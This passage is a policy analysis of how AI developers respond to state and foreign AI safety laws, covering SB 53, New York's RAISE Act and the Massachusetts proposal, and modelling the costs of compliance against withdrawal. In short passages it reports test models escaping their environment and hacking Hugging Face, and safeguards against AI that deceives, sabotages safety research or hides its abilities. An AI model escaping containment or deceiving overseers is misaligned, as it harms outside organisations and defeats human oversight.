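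Massachusetts's size had not changed between the two laws; it has about 2.1 percent of new car sales, by the California Air Resources Board's count. But the second law required a new system, and the companies could avoid this requirement by switching off a single feature. It made little sense to redesign cars for the whole country to keep that feature working in Massachusetts while the law was still in court.

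New York's low-price broadband law led to a similar partial withdrawal. Since January 2025, it has required larger internet providers to offer low-income households a basic service for $15 a month or a faster one for $20. AT&T stopped selling Internet Air, its wireless home internet service, in the state on the day enforcement began, but kept its much larger mobile phone business there.

Verizon and Charter, which had far more home internet customers in New York, stayed and offered the cheaper plans. They had already run cables to millions of homes and could not move them to another state. AT&T had no such network there, so it could give up Internet Air without abandoning much equipment.

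The price rule also cost AT&T more with each additional eligible customer. If AT&T normally charged $60 a month, it would lose $480 a year in revenue for each customer who switched to a $20 plan, or $4.8 million a year for ten thousand such customers. The cost of Hawaii's reserve rule for cryptocurrency had likewise grown with Coinbase's business.

An AI developer could also withdraw only one product from a state, such as a free chatbot or an image generator, and keep selling its models to businesses there. This would help only if the law were tied to that product, and the Massachusetts Senate text is not.

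### Comparing the cases

The cases below are in order of how far companies applied the state's rule elsewhere. The divisibility ratings are judgments about how easily a company could treat the state differently.

| Rule | Share of the US market or population | Divisibility | Main kind of cost | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont food labels | 0.2% | Low | Mostly fixed | Large makers relabeled nationally, while some products left Vermont |
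| Massachusetts repair law of 2012 | About 2% | Fairly low | Mostly fixed | Carmakers agreed to similar rules nationwide |
| California net neutrality | About 12% | Fairly low | Lost revenue | AT&T ended its program nationwide |
| California car emissions | 11%, and at least 23.8% with other states | Medium | Design cost and cost per car | Separate versions at first, later cleaner cars nationwide |
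| California privacy law | About 12% | High | Lost revenue per user | Some extended the rights, others hid the link |
| California pork | 13% | Medium | Cost per pig | Separate supply for California |
| Massachusetts repair law of 2020 | 2.1% | High | Redesign | Subaru and Kia disabled a feature, most others waited |
| New York broadband prices | About 6% | High | Lost revenue per customer | AT&T withdrew one product, larger rivals complied |

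Market size alone is a poor predictor of how far a state's rule spreads. Vermont was by far the smallest market, yet its rule had one of the widest effects. California accounted for 13 percent of the pork market, but its rule led mostly to a separate supply for the state. The rules that spread furthest were cheap to extend to other states and hard to limit to one.

A state's market still has to be worth the cost of complying with its law. General Mills complied with Vermont's law partly because the new label cost so little that even Vermont's sales justified it. If the law had required a new factory, the company would probably have stopped selling there. Holyoak gives the example of an imaginary Iowa rule on lobster cages, which Atlantic fishermen could ignore because they could afford to lose Iowa's 3.2 million people, but not California's nearly 39 million.

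None of these companies left a state completely. AT&T kept its phone customers in New York, and Subaru kept selling cars in Massachusetts. A company with several products can withdraw only the one that a rule makes unprofitable, so partial withdrawal is a more realistic threat than full departure.

### Why famous cases can mislead

Eight cases cannot show how often state rules spread, especially when people remember them because they were unusual. A company that prints a separate label for one state rarely makes the news. Bradford wrote that earlier research had not explained the California effect's scope "beyond anecdotes and individual examples".

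Selective coverage could make the California effect look much more common than it is. Suppose states pass 100 strict product rules and 10 of them spread nationwide. If reporters and scholars write about 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, nearly half of the 17 cases they cover will show a California effect, compared with 10 percent of all the rules.

A second problem is that these judgments about divisibility were made after the companies had acted. AT&T's data program may seem hard to divide only because the company ended it everywhere, and connected-car services may seem easy to divide only because Subaru switched them off in one state. If AT&T had kept the program outside California, observers might have called it easy to divide because phone companies always know where their customers are. A fair test would rate each product's divisibility before anyone knew what the company would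 do.

Studies that cover a whole industry avoid some of these problems. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) examined car emission standards across many developing countries and found that those exporting more cars and parts to places with strict standards tended to have stricter standards themselves, as Vogel's theory predicts. The pattern does not prove that exports caused the stricter rules, since a government that wants a modern car industry might encourage both. The study also looked at the laws countries passed, which can differ from what carmakers sell.

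The Japanese fuel economy study comes closer to measuring cause and effect because it compares similar cars from the same companies. It found a partial spread of about one-third, in an industry that scholars chose partly because they expected to find the effect there. Both studies support the theory for cars, but neither shows how often it works for software.

### What the theory predicted for AI

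*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), the first detailed forecast of this effect for AI, was published before ChatGPT's release. It tentatively concluded that parts of the EU's proposed AI Act would change both products and laws elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest effect from the rules for "high-risk" products such as medical devices, a category they estimated at 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market.

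They based much of the forecast on when a developer has to make a change. If a rule affects a basic feature, the developer may have to build two versions early and maintain both, which they called "early forking". A second frontier model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Adding a notice that users are talking to a machine costs almost nothing, and the developer can do it at the end, for one place only. Even then, they saw a modest chance that companies would keep such notices everywhere, because removing them might look dishonest.

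Siegmann and Anderljung expected that requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency and cybersecurity would spread more readily than rules for products that already differ by region, such as credit scoring. Their prediction applies fairly well to the state frontier laws, which mainly concern how a company manages and reports risk. A developer would gain little by running a less careful safety program for the same model in other states.

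Required evaluations resemble Vermont's labels in that their cost does not rise when the developer offers the model in the other 49 states. But an evaluation changes the model only if the developer fixes a problem that the evaluators find. If the developer publishes the report without changing the model, people in Ohio get more information about the same model.

A release date is much easier to divide between markets. Film distributors once used region codes on DVDs to release the same film at different times around the world, and Bradford lists DVDs among the products to which the Brussels effect is unlikely to apply. A developer could launch a model in 49 states while it waited for approval in the fiftieth. One state's approval requirement might therefore make the model safer everywhere if the developer changed the model to win approval, but the requirement would not by itself delay release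 elsewhere.

The most important part of the 2022 forecast has had little chance to come true. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk products. No well-known study compares AI products inside and outside the EU before and after the act the way Ito and colleagues compared cars.

The spread of laws is easier to see. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that California's AI rules might influence federal ones, and the rules later influenced the draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. SB 53 also became the model for the Massachusetts text and New York's rewritten RAISE Act.

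But New York moved toward California by dropping its own ban on unsafe releases. Vogel's theory predicts that companies will adopt the stricter rule because they cannot afford to ignore a large market. In New York, the companies lobbied before the stricter rule took effect, so they never had to decide whether following one standard would be cheaper than following two.

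## How AI companies have responded to state and foreign rules

AI companies and their trade groups warned that California and New York could lose access to advanced models if they passed strict safety laws. Neither state ended up with a ban on unsafe releases, so the warnings about such a ban remain untested. California has enforced a lighter law since January 2026, and developers have published the documents it requires and kept serving the state. Companies have blocked or delayed AI products in other places, mostly because of privacy rules or bans on particular uses.

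### What companies and critics predicted

In August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, the California bill he sponsored. The company predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. It also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". OpenAI did not threaten to take either step itself, and it did not name any model that Californians would lose.

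According to Fortune (2024), Wiener called the claim that companies would leave California a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to anyone serving Californians. A developer that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would still have to comply. His reply is less effective against Lofgren's other warning, since a company based outside California could have stopped serving the state.

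Opponents of New York's RAISE Act made similar predictions in 2025. Trade groups wrote in a joint letter published by the R Street Institute (2025) that companies "may hesitate to deploy advanced AI tools here". The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, expected providers of free models to forbid New York companies from using them. It argued that these providers could not prevent the harms they would be liable for, because they cannot control what others do with a model. The Alliance also thought developers would probably not offer advanced models in New York, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

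Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the act, answered that New York has the third-largest economy of any state and that the bill was relatively light in its demands. In TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, he said companies might act out of "political pettiness" but had no economic reason to withhold their models.

Two months later, Bores and his Senate co-sponsor pointed to the European Union's new code of practice for AI developers. They argued that companies could hardly call such rules unworkable after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others had signed the code voluntarily (Gounardes and Bores, 2025, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*). The signatures are good evidence that large developers can accept written risk management. They provide little evidence about a ban on unsafe releases, because the code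 does not make developers wait for a regulator's approval.

### What developers did under California's law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said much of it evolved from practices the company had followed for years. It had first published a policy on extreme risks in 2023 and already released a system card with each new model.

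OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both the framework that California requires and the public summary that the EU's code of practice calls for. Neither company wrote a separate safety policy for models used in California. Both frameworks apply to models used across the country, so the companies are following California's requirements nationwide.

Compliance also required little change from the major developers. The state's emergency services office (Cal OES) acknowledges on its reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, that they were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though it found some developers' reporting inconsistent or insufficient. CSIS likewise found that, across the states, bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the most burdensome proposals failed. A company's compliance with a law that requires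 what it already does is weak evidence of how it would respond to a release gate, which could keep a finished model off the market for months.

SB 53 makes it harder for a company to drop its commitments later, which is one reason Anthropic supported it. But Anthropic and OpenAI have each kept a voluntary document alongside the one they use to comply with the law. Anthropic's is its older Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says includes practices that go beyond the law. California would probably struggle to penalize a company for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary document.

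#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, before OpenAI had published its separate legal framework, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first well-known accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the framework called for such models to have protections against an AI system that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

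OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company had said in the safety report it released with the model that these safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work on long tasks without supervision. It also conceded to Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No penalty against OpenAI under SB 53 is publicly known. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires a company only to follow a safety plan it chose itself and to be honest about it. The dispute also shows how a vague plan helps the company. If OpenAI may use its launch-day report to settle what an ambiguous plan means, the plan will rarely delay a launch.

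#### Incidents outside the law

Developers report critical safety incidents to California confidentially, so outsiders can't count the reports. The state's first yearly summary is not due until 2027.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. None of these incidents, the best known of 2026, triggered SB 53's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI revealed its own voluntarily.

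In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. OpenAI made its request near the end of the legislative session, and in December California legislators were still proposing to regulate model development.

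*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and on government bodies to check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Without that information, the state can do little to check companies' claims.

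#### No known case of a model withheld from California

No developer is known to have withheld a frontier model from California because of SB 53. The notable delays of 2026 had other causes. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. In August, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model over cyber risk. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release.

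These decisions suggest that developers can sometimes tolerate a delay. But the companies chose how long each delay lasted and could end it whenever they were satisfied. A state approval process would take that choice away from them.

CSIS reports that in June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive blocking people who are not US citizens from using the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. This went further than any state had. Citizenship is harder to check than location because IP and billing addresses don't reveal it.

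### Support for Illinois and the split over Massachusetts

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, supported Illinois's SB 315, the strictest frontier AI law that any state has enacted. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised the legislature's "bipartisan leadership" in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic said it had been the first AI lab to back the bill. Other technology companies and their trade groups lobbied hard against it, according to NYU Stern.

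OpenAI had earlier supported a different Illinois bill, which would have shielded AI companies from liability for catastrophic harm. Lehane later called the company's blanket support for that bill an oversight and said OpenAI had never favored the liability protection.

OpenAI has a strategic reason to support some state laws. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps toward a common baseline. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become a national standard. OpenAI had already proposed in June that the three laws be written into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A state helps this plan by copying Illinois's law and disrupts it by adding a new kind of duty.

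OpenAI wants Massachusetts to follow the Illinois law instead of requiring evaluations several times a year. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. Google also opposes the Massachusetts proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

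Anthropic called the Massachusetts text "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Anthropic already gives a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's, and the law would require its competitors to make comparable arrangements. Anthropic may sincerely believe that outside evaluation makes AI safer, but it would also have less to change than rivals that give evaluators less access.

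Large AI developers are also used to outside testing. CSIS lists agreements under which Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI let a federal center evaluate models before release. The Massachusetts proposal would add a fixed schedule and a public report that the developer does not control.

#### Would frequent evaluations delay security models?

OpenAI mainly warns that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the attacks legislators fear. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners repair them before criminals use them, so a delay could leave those flaws open to attack for longer.

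The Senate text does not make a developer wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. An evaluation could delay a release only indirectly, for example if the same employees prepared releases and assisted evaluators. If each evaluation occupied 20 safety employees for three weeks, four evaluations a year would take 240 weeks of work. That is only 2.5 percent of the working time of a 200-person team whose members each work 48 weeks a year.

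But the average leaves out a possible bottleneck. If those 20 people were the only ones who could run the final tests on a new model, an evaluation at the wrong moment could delay a launch by three weeks. The company could reduce this risk by training more staff or choosing when to publish the risk reports that trigger evaluations. It could also give a security model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. OpenAI's objection would be much stronger against a law that required the evaluation to finish before release.

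#### No public threat to leave Massachusetts

Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have threatened to leave Massachusetts. OpenAI has publicly argued that inconsistent state laws cause confusion. CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the dispute, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both lobbying legislators over the final text.

A company has little reason to make such a threat while the bill could still fail in a conference committee. The threat would anger customers in the state and might bring the proposal more attention. Developers could apply gentler pressure by saying they would rather invest elsewhere. Governor Maura Healey is trying to attract AI companies and keep startup founders from leaving, Ryan reported, and she did not include the safety rules in her economic development proposal.

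The companies also disagree about how long states should keep this power. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that Congress override state law only in the areas it chooses to regulate, and that states keep their authority if there is no strong federal law. OpenAI's plan relies more on a single national standard. If Congress does not act, OpenAI will have to decide whether to comply with a Massachusetts law that it considers excessive.

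### AI products blocked or delayed abroad

TechCrunch wrote in 2025 that warnings that companies would withhold their best models had largely come true in Europe. Companies have held back many AI products there but have usually released them later.

#### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training on this data, had told people too little about it, and did not check users' ages. A recent security failure had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

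In April the authority listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored the service on April 28, about four weeks after the block. It had published more information about how it used personal data and added a form that let Europeans object to training on their data. New Italian users had to give a date of birth, and existing ones had to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent.

OpenAI's changes to forms and notices for Italy took weeks, and it could limit some of them to Europe. It did not have to retrain its model or keep a separate one for Italy. If the Italian authority had required OpenAI to remove all Italians' personal data from the model, the company would have faced a far more expensive choice.

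When the same authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its use of personal data in January 2025, however, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. A developer without staff or property in a place has much less to lose by refusing to cooperate.

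#### Late releases in the European Union

Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July. In June, Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Google for the whole EU, said the company had not given it enough information. Before the launch, Google gave users more information and more control over their data. It also agreed to report back to the regulator after three months.

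Meta launched its Meta AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 but not in the EU until March 2025. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the company had paused both the European launch and its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. The version it launched in the EU could only chat in text, and Meta had not trained it on European users' data. Meta began that training two months later, after improving its notices to users and the form they could use to object.

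Other companies delayed products without a regulator's order. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU about 12 weeks later. Anthropic opened its Claude app to Europeans in May 2024, ten months after opening it to Americans, although European businesses could already use its models through an API. Apple delayed its iPhone AI features in the EU for about five months and blamed a competition law that could force it to open its system to rivals.

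It is hard to tell how much of each delay regulation caused. A company may also need time to translate a product, hire support staff or find enough computing power. Companies have an incentive to blame regulators for a late launch, especially while lobbying to change the rules.

The EU has about 450 million people, so companies had a strong reason to finish the legal work. A small state is a much smaller market, and a developer might give the legal work there low priority. However, most of these delays affected consumer apps or features, and only some affected access to the underlying models.

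#### Licenses that exclude Europeans

Meta used licenses to keep some open-weight models out of the EU. Its Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, included versions that could process images as well as text. Meta did not license those versions to people living in the EU or companies based there. It had complained that European regulation was unpredictable. Its Llama 4 license, in April 2025, contained the same exclusion.

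The exclusion had a large exception, which let Europeans use products that somebody elsewhere had built with the models. A French company could not build an app on Llama's image model, but its employees could use an app that an American company had built on it. The AI Alliance predicted this type of exclusion for New York. A developer can write one with almost no effort, but it is as hard to enforce as any other limit on open weights.

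### AI products blocked in individual states

In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, now blocks Illinois users, according to AEI, the think tank that compared the three frontier laws. People who download it there see a message urging them to email their legislators, much like the one Aylo showed in Utah. According to Fortune (2025), the message complains that the state banned apps like Ash but left the unregulated chatbots it was worried about free to cause harm.

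Earkick, a similar app, used to call its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" on its website but now calls it a "chatbot for self care", according to Newsday. People in every state can see the website, so Illinois's law changed how the company advertised nationally. The chatbot itself may not behave any differently.

The law threatened Ash's whole business in Illinois. ChatGPT, which stayed available there, is a general chatbot with many uses besides therapy. Other states set conditions that therapy apps can meet without giving up their main function. Utah lets therapy chatbots operate if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data, while New York requires them to detect signs of self-harm and direct people to help (Quartz, 2026).

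Illinois also lost some products because of its 2008 law on biometric data, which requires written consent before a company scans someone's face. People can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so scanning 100,000 users without valid consent could cost a company $100 million. Google did not offer Illinois or Texas users its popular 2018 feature that matched selfies with paintings. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognizes faces, in Illinois. In 2022 Meta switched off some face filters and avatars in Illinois and Texas, even though it denied that the states' laws covered them.

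Laws against certain AI-generated images give companies another reason to remove a single feature. In January 2026, after users created sexualized images of real people with xAI's Grok chatbot, xAI's sister company X said it would block such requests where the images were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok entirely, but they restored access within about three weeks, after X promised better safeguards. X kept the rest of the chatbot available where it blocked the images, so it lost relatively little from each local ban.

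The table classifies the main cases by what the company did.

| Product and place | Response | How long | What the government obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, California | Compliance everywhere | Since January 2026 | Published frameworks and reports |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Withdrawal | About 4 weeks | Privacy notices, a right to object, age declarations |
| Bard, EU | Staggered release | About 4 months after the US | More information and user controls |
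| Meta AI, EU | Staggered release | 18 months after the US | A delay in training on Europeans' posts and better notices |
| Sora, EU | Staggered release | About 12 weeks after the US | Nothing publicly known |
| Llama image models, EU | Withdrawal by license | Since September 2024 | Nothing publicly known |
| Ash, Illinois | Withdrawal | Since 2025 | The app stopped serving the state |
| Face filters, Illinois and Texas | Feature removed | From 2022 | Less face scanning without clear consent |
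| Grok's sexualized images, where illegal | Feature removed | From January 2026 | A promise to block the images |

Of these cases, the European delays are the closest to a requirement for approval before release, because companies sometimes held back a finished product in response to a regulator's questions. But the companies did not need a government license and could have launched and risked a fine. Meta waited 18 months anyway. A developer that needed a state's approval would have less control over its release date.

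## When withdrawal costs more than compliance

A developer deciding whether to keep serving a state can compare the yearly cost of complying with the yearly cost of leaving. The figures are uncertain, but even rough ones show that a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic would rarely save money by leaving Massachusetts, though a smaller developer might.

### The cost of each option

Suppose a state requires outside evaluations and also forbids a developer to release a new model there until the evaluators have finished. That is stricter than the Massachusetts Senate text, which doesn't make releases wait. The developer's costs depend on seven quantities:

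- F is the fixed yearly cost of complying, such as evaluators' fees and staff time.
- T is the number of days a year for which the law keeps the newest model off the market.
- π is the extra profit that a new model earns each day across the United States.
- s is the state's share of the company's US profit.
- Π is the company's total yearly US profit before fixed costs, meaning what customers pay minus the cost of serving them.
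- K is the profit the company would lose from customers that operate in several states and would drop a supplier that had left one of them.
- G is the value to the company of discouraging other states from passing similar laws.

If the company complies and holds the new model back everywhere, it pays for the evaluations and loses the new model's profit nationwide. If it complies but releases the model in other states first, it still pays for the evaluations but loses that profit only in the one state. If it withdraws from the state, it avoids the cost of the evaluations but gives up everything it earns there.

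All figures in the example below are assumptions. The company earns $10 billion a year in US profit before fixed costs, 2.5 percent of it from the state. Compliance costs $20 million a year, the delay is 30 days, and a new model adds $5 million a day.

| Option | Formula | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and hold the release everywhere | F + Tπ | $170 million |
| Comply and stagger the release | F + sTπ | $23.75 million |
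| Withdraw from the state | sΠ + K − G | $250 million + K − G |
| Disobey | Expected penalties and the cost of court orders | Depends on enforcement |

A staggered release is far cheaper than withdrawal because the company keeps selling its older models in the state while it waits. If K and G are both zero, withdrawal is cheaper only when the state's share of profit is very small:

s < F ÷ (Π − Tπ) = $20 million ÷ $9,850 million ≈ 0.2%

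Only Vermont and Wyoming have economies that small relative to the country's. If the company couldn't stagger its releases and had to either hold the model back everywhere or leave the state, the threshold would rise to 1.7 percent, and about 30 states have a smaller share of the national economy than that.

Under the Massachusetts Senate text, T is zero, so holding back and staggering each cost $20 million. The company only has to compare that with the $250 million it would lose by leaving.

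### What would change the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the state's share at 2.5 percent. The last column gives the share below which leaving would be cheaper than staggering.

| Change | Hold everywhere | Stagger | Withdraw | Leaving is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $170 million | $23.75 million | $250 million | 0.2% |
| F rises to $100 million | $250 million | $103.75 million | $250 million | 1.0% |
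| T rises to 180 days | $920 million | $42.5 million | $250 million | 0.22% |
| G rises to $100 million | $170 million | $23.75 million | $150 million | 1.2% |

A six-month delay barely moves the threshold, because the company's losses from the delay and from leaving are both smaller in a smaller state. The fixed cost matters more because it doesn't shrink with the state. The law would have to cost the company more than $246 million a year to make it worth leaving a state that provides 2.5 percent of its profit.

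#### The value of discouraging other states

Leaving costs the company $226.25 million a year more than staggering, so G would have to exceed that amount to justify leaving. If every other state copied the law and all the states accepted the same evaluations, the company's yearly cost would rise from $23.75 million to $170 million. Preventing this would save $146.25 million a year, which is too little to justify leaving even if the company were certain that it would stop the other states.

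The result changes if each state demands its own evaluations. Forty-nine more sets at $20 million each would raise the possible saving to about $1.1 billion a year, and a 20 percent chance of achieving it would justify leaving. If states accept each other's evaluations, developers therefore have much less reason to leave the first state to deter the others.

A company might also leave for one year to keep other states from acting. If those states would accept shared evaluations and the departure delayed them for five years, the company would save about $731 million. It would need a 31 percent chance of success to break even. Aylo's experience suggests the chance is lower, since age-verification laws spread to 27 states while Aylo was blocking one state after another.

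#### When the state refuses approval

If an approval requirement is in force and the state rejects a model, the company cannot offer it there, but it can still sell its older, approved models. If going without the new model would cost the company $5 million a day nationally, going without it for a year in a state that provides 2.5 percent of its profit would cost about $46 million. The company would have no reason to give up its other sales in the state too, unless seeking approval was very expensive.

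The state would then have kept a dangerous model from its own residents but not from people elsewhere. The company could accept the $46 million loss, so whether it changed the model to win approval would depend on how much the change cost.

A law could instead forbid release anywhere until the state approves. William Jay said on the a16z panel that some state filing rules already work like this. If a refusal lasted a year, a company that obeyed would lose $1.8 billion. It would much rather challenge the law in court, where it would have a strong case, or leave the state at a cost of $250 million, provided that leaving ended the duty.

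#### When leaving does not end the duty

The formula for withdrawal applies only if a company owes nothing once it has left. If the duty continues, the company pays F and also loses its sales, so leaving costs it $270 million in the example. It would leave only to pressure legislators. The duty would continue for OpenAI and Anthropic if they withdrew from California, but probably not if they withdrew from Massachusetts and had no staff or customers there.

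#### When a company cannot separate one group of users

A staggered release costs a company little only if it can tell which users have to wait. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when federal export restrictions on its Mythos and Fable models depended on citizenship. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all its customers (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a national security review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and customers began to regain access the next day.

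Under a state law, a developer might likewise hold a new model back from every national company with staff in Massachusetts, because it could not see which employees were using the model. If those companies and the state's other customers brought in 20 percent of the developer's profit, the staggered release would cost $50 million instead of $23.75 million. That is still a fifth of the cost of leaving, and a developer that left would face the same problem with national customers.

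### How much of a developer's business is in one state

No frontier developer publishes the share of its profit that comes from each state, but a state's share of the US economy is one rough guide to it. The table uses official 2024 figures and keeps the example's other assumptions.

| State | Share of US economy | Cost of staggering | Cost of withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 14% | $41 million | $1.4 billion |
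| New York | 8% | $32 million | $800 million |
| Illinois | 4% | $26 million | $400 million |
| Massachusetts | 2.7% | $24 million | $270 million |
| Vermont | 0.16% | $20 million | $16 million |

California's share of AI use is larger than its share of the economy. The state accounted for about 25 percent of US use of Anthropic's Claude, 2.13 times its share of working-age Americans, according to Axios' *California is among the top states for AI use* (2025). At 25 percent, the company in the example would lose $2.5 billion a year by leaving California.

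These numbers come from the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use its products. In the first edition with state data, Anthropic ranked Washington, D.C. highest, with a share of use 3.82 times its share of the population, and Utah just behind. Use has since become a little more even across states. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the ten highest-use states' share of use, adjusted for population, had fallen from 40 to 38 percent.

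The example's 2.5 percent for Massachusetts falls between the state's shares of the US population (about 2.1 percent) and the US economy. The true figure may be higher. Massachusetts has many programmers and scientists, and Anthropic found in its January 2026 edition that the makeup of a state's workforce is a key factor in how much its residents use Claude. If Massachusetts residents used AI as heavily as Californians do, the state's share would be about 4.5 percent, and leaving it would cost the developer $450 million.

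But the state figures cover one company's chat service and include people who pay nothing. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the amount of text its models process, rather than from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A Boston company may pay for AI that runs inside software used across the country, so a state's share of chats could be well above or below its share of profit.

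### What the largest developers earn

Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public, and added its third-quarter results a week later. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and almost $17 billion in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At the third-quarter rate, it would bring in about $68 billion a year.

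OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter and an annualized rate of roughly $50 billion at the end of September. The rate was about the same at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts all the sales its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its partners' sales.

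If half of each company's sales are in the United States and 40 percent of that revenue remains after the cost of serving customers, Π, the yearly US profit before fixed costs, would be $10 billion for OpenAI, as in the example, and $13.6 billion for Anthropic.

Anthropic's accounts provide a partial check. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges. On $17 billion of revenue, that is about $2.5 billion a quarter, or $10 billion a year. This figure is too high for the comparison because it covers worldwide profit, but also too low because Anthropic has already subtracted research and other fixed costs.

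OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, but leaving Massachusetts wouldn't necessarily reduce that loss, because training a model costs the same with or without customers there. Blocking the state's free ChatGPT users might save some money, though OpenAI would lose the chance to sell them subscriptions or show them advertising.

A shortage of computing power also makes leaving a state less costly. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than computing under its long-term contracts. If it lost customers in one state, it could rent less at short notice. Once more of its long-term capacity is running, it will save less by turning customers away. Rijo puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it will owe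 that money whether or not it serves Massachusetts.

#### The profit from a new model

The assumed $5 million a day is also plausible. Anthropic took in about $57 million more per day in the third quarter than in the second. If half of that increase came from the United States, new models caused half of the growth, and 40 percent of the added revenue was profit, new models added about $5.7 million a day in US profit. This is only a rough check, because the company doesn't report how much of its growth comes from new models, and some of the growth came from customers who would otherwise have bought more of the old models.

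#### The customers that operate in many states

By the end of September, about 250 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $10 million over the previous year, and more than 1,900 had each paid at least $1 million. Many of these customers will have employees in several states. If 25 of the 250 largest switched to a rival because Anthropic had left Massachusetts, Anthropic would lose at least $250 million in revenue, or $100 million in profit at the same 40 percent margin. That would raise the cost of leaving from $250 million to at least $350 million.

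Lost customers may be worth more than they pay today. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers it already had a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. That is unlikely to continue, since the company's quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. But a developer that left a state for a year while its customers there were still increasing their spending could lose much of that growth to competitors.

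### What compliance would cost

No well-known estimate exists of what the Massachusetts evaluations would cost, and there is little market yet from which to take a price. An estimate can be built from the work involved, but all the figures below are assumptions:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
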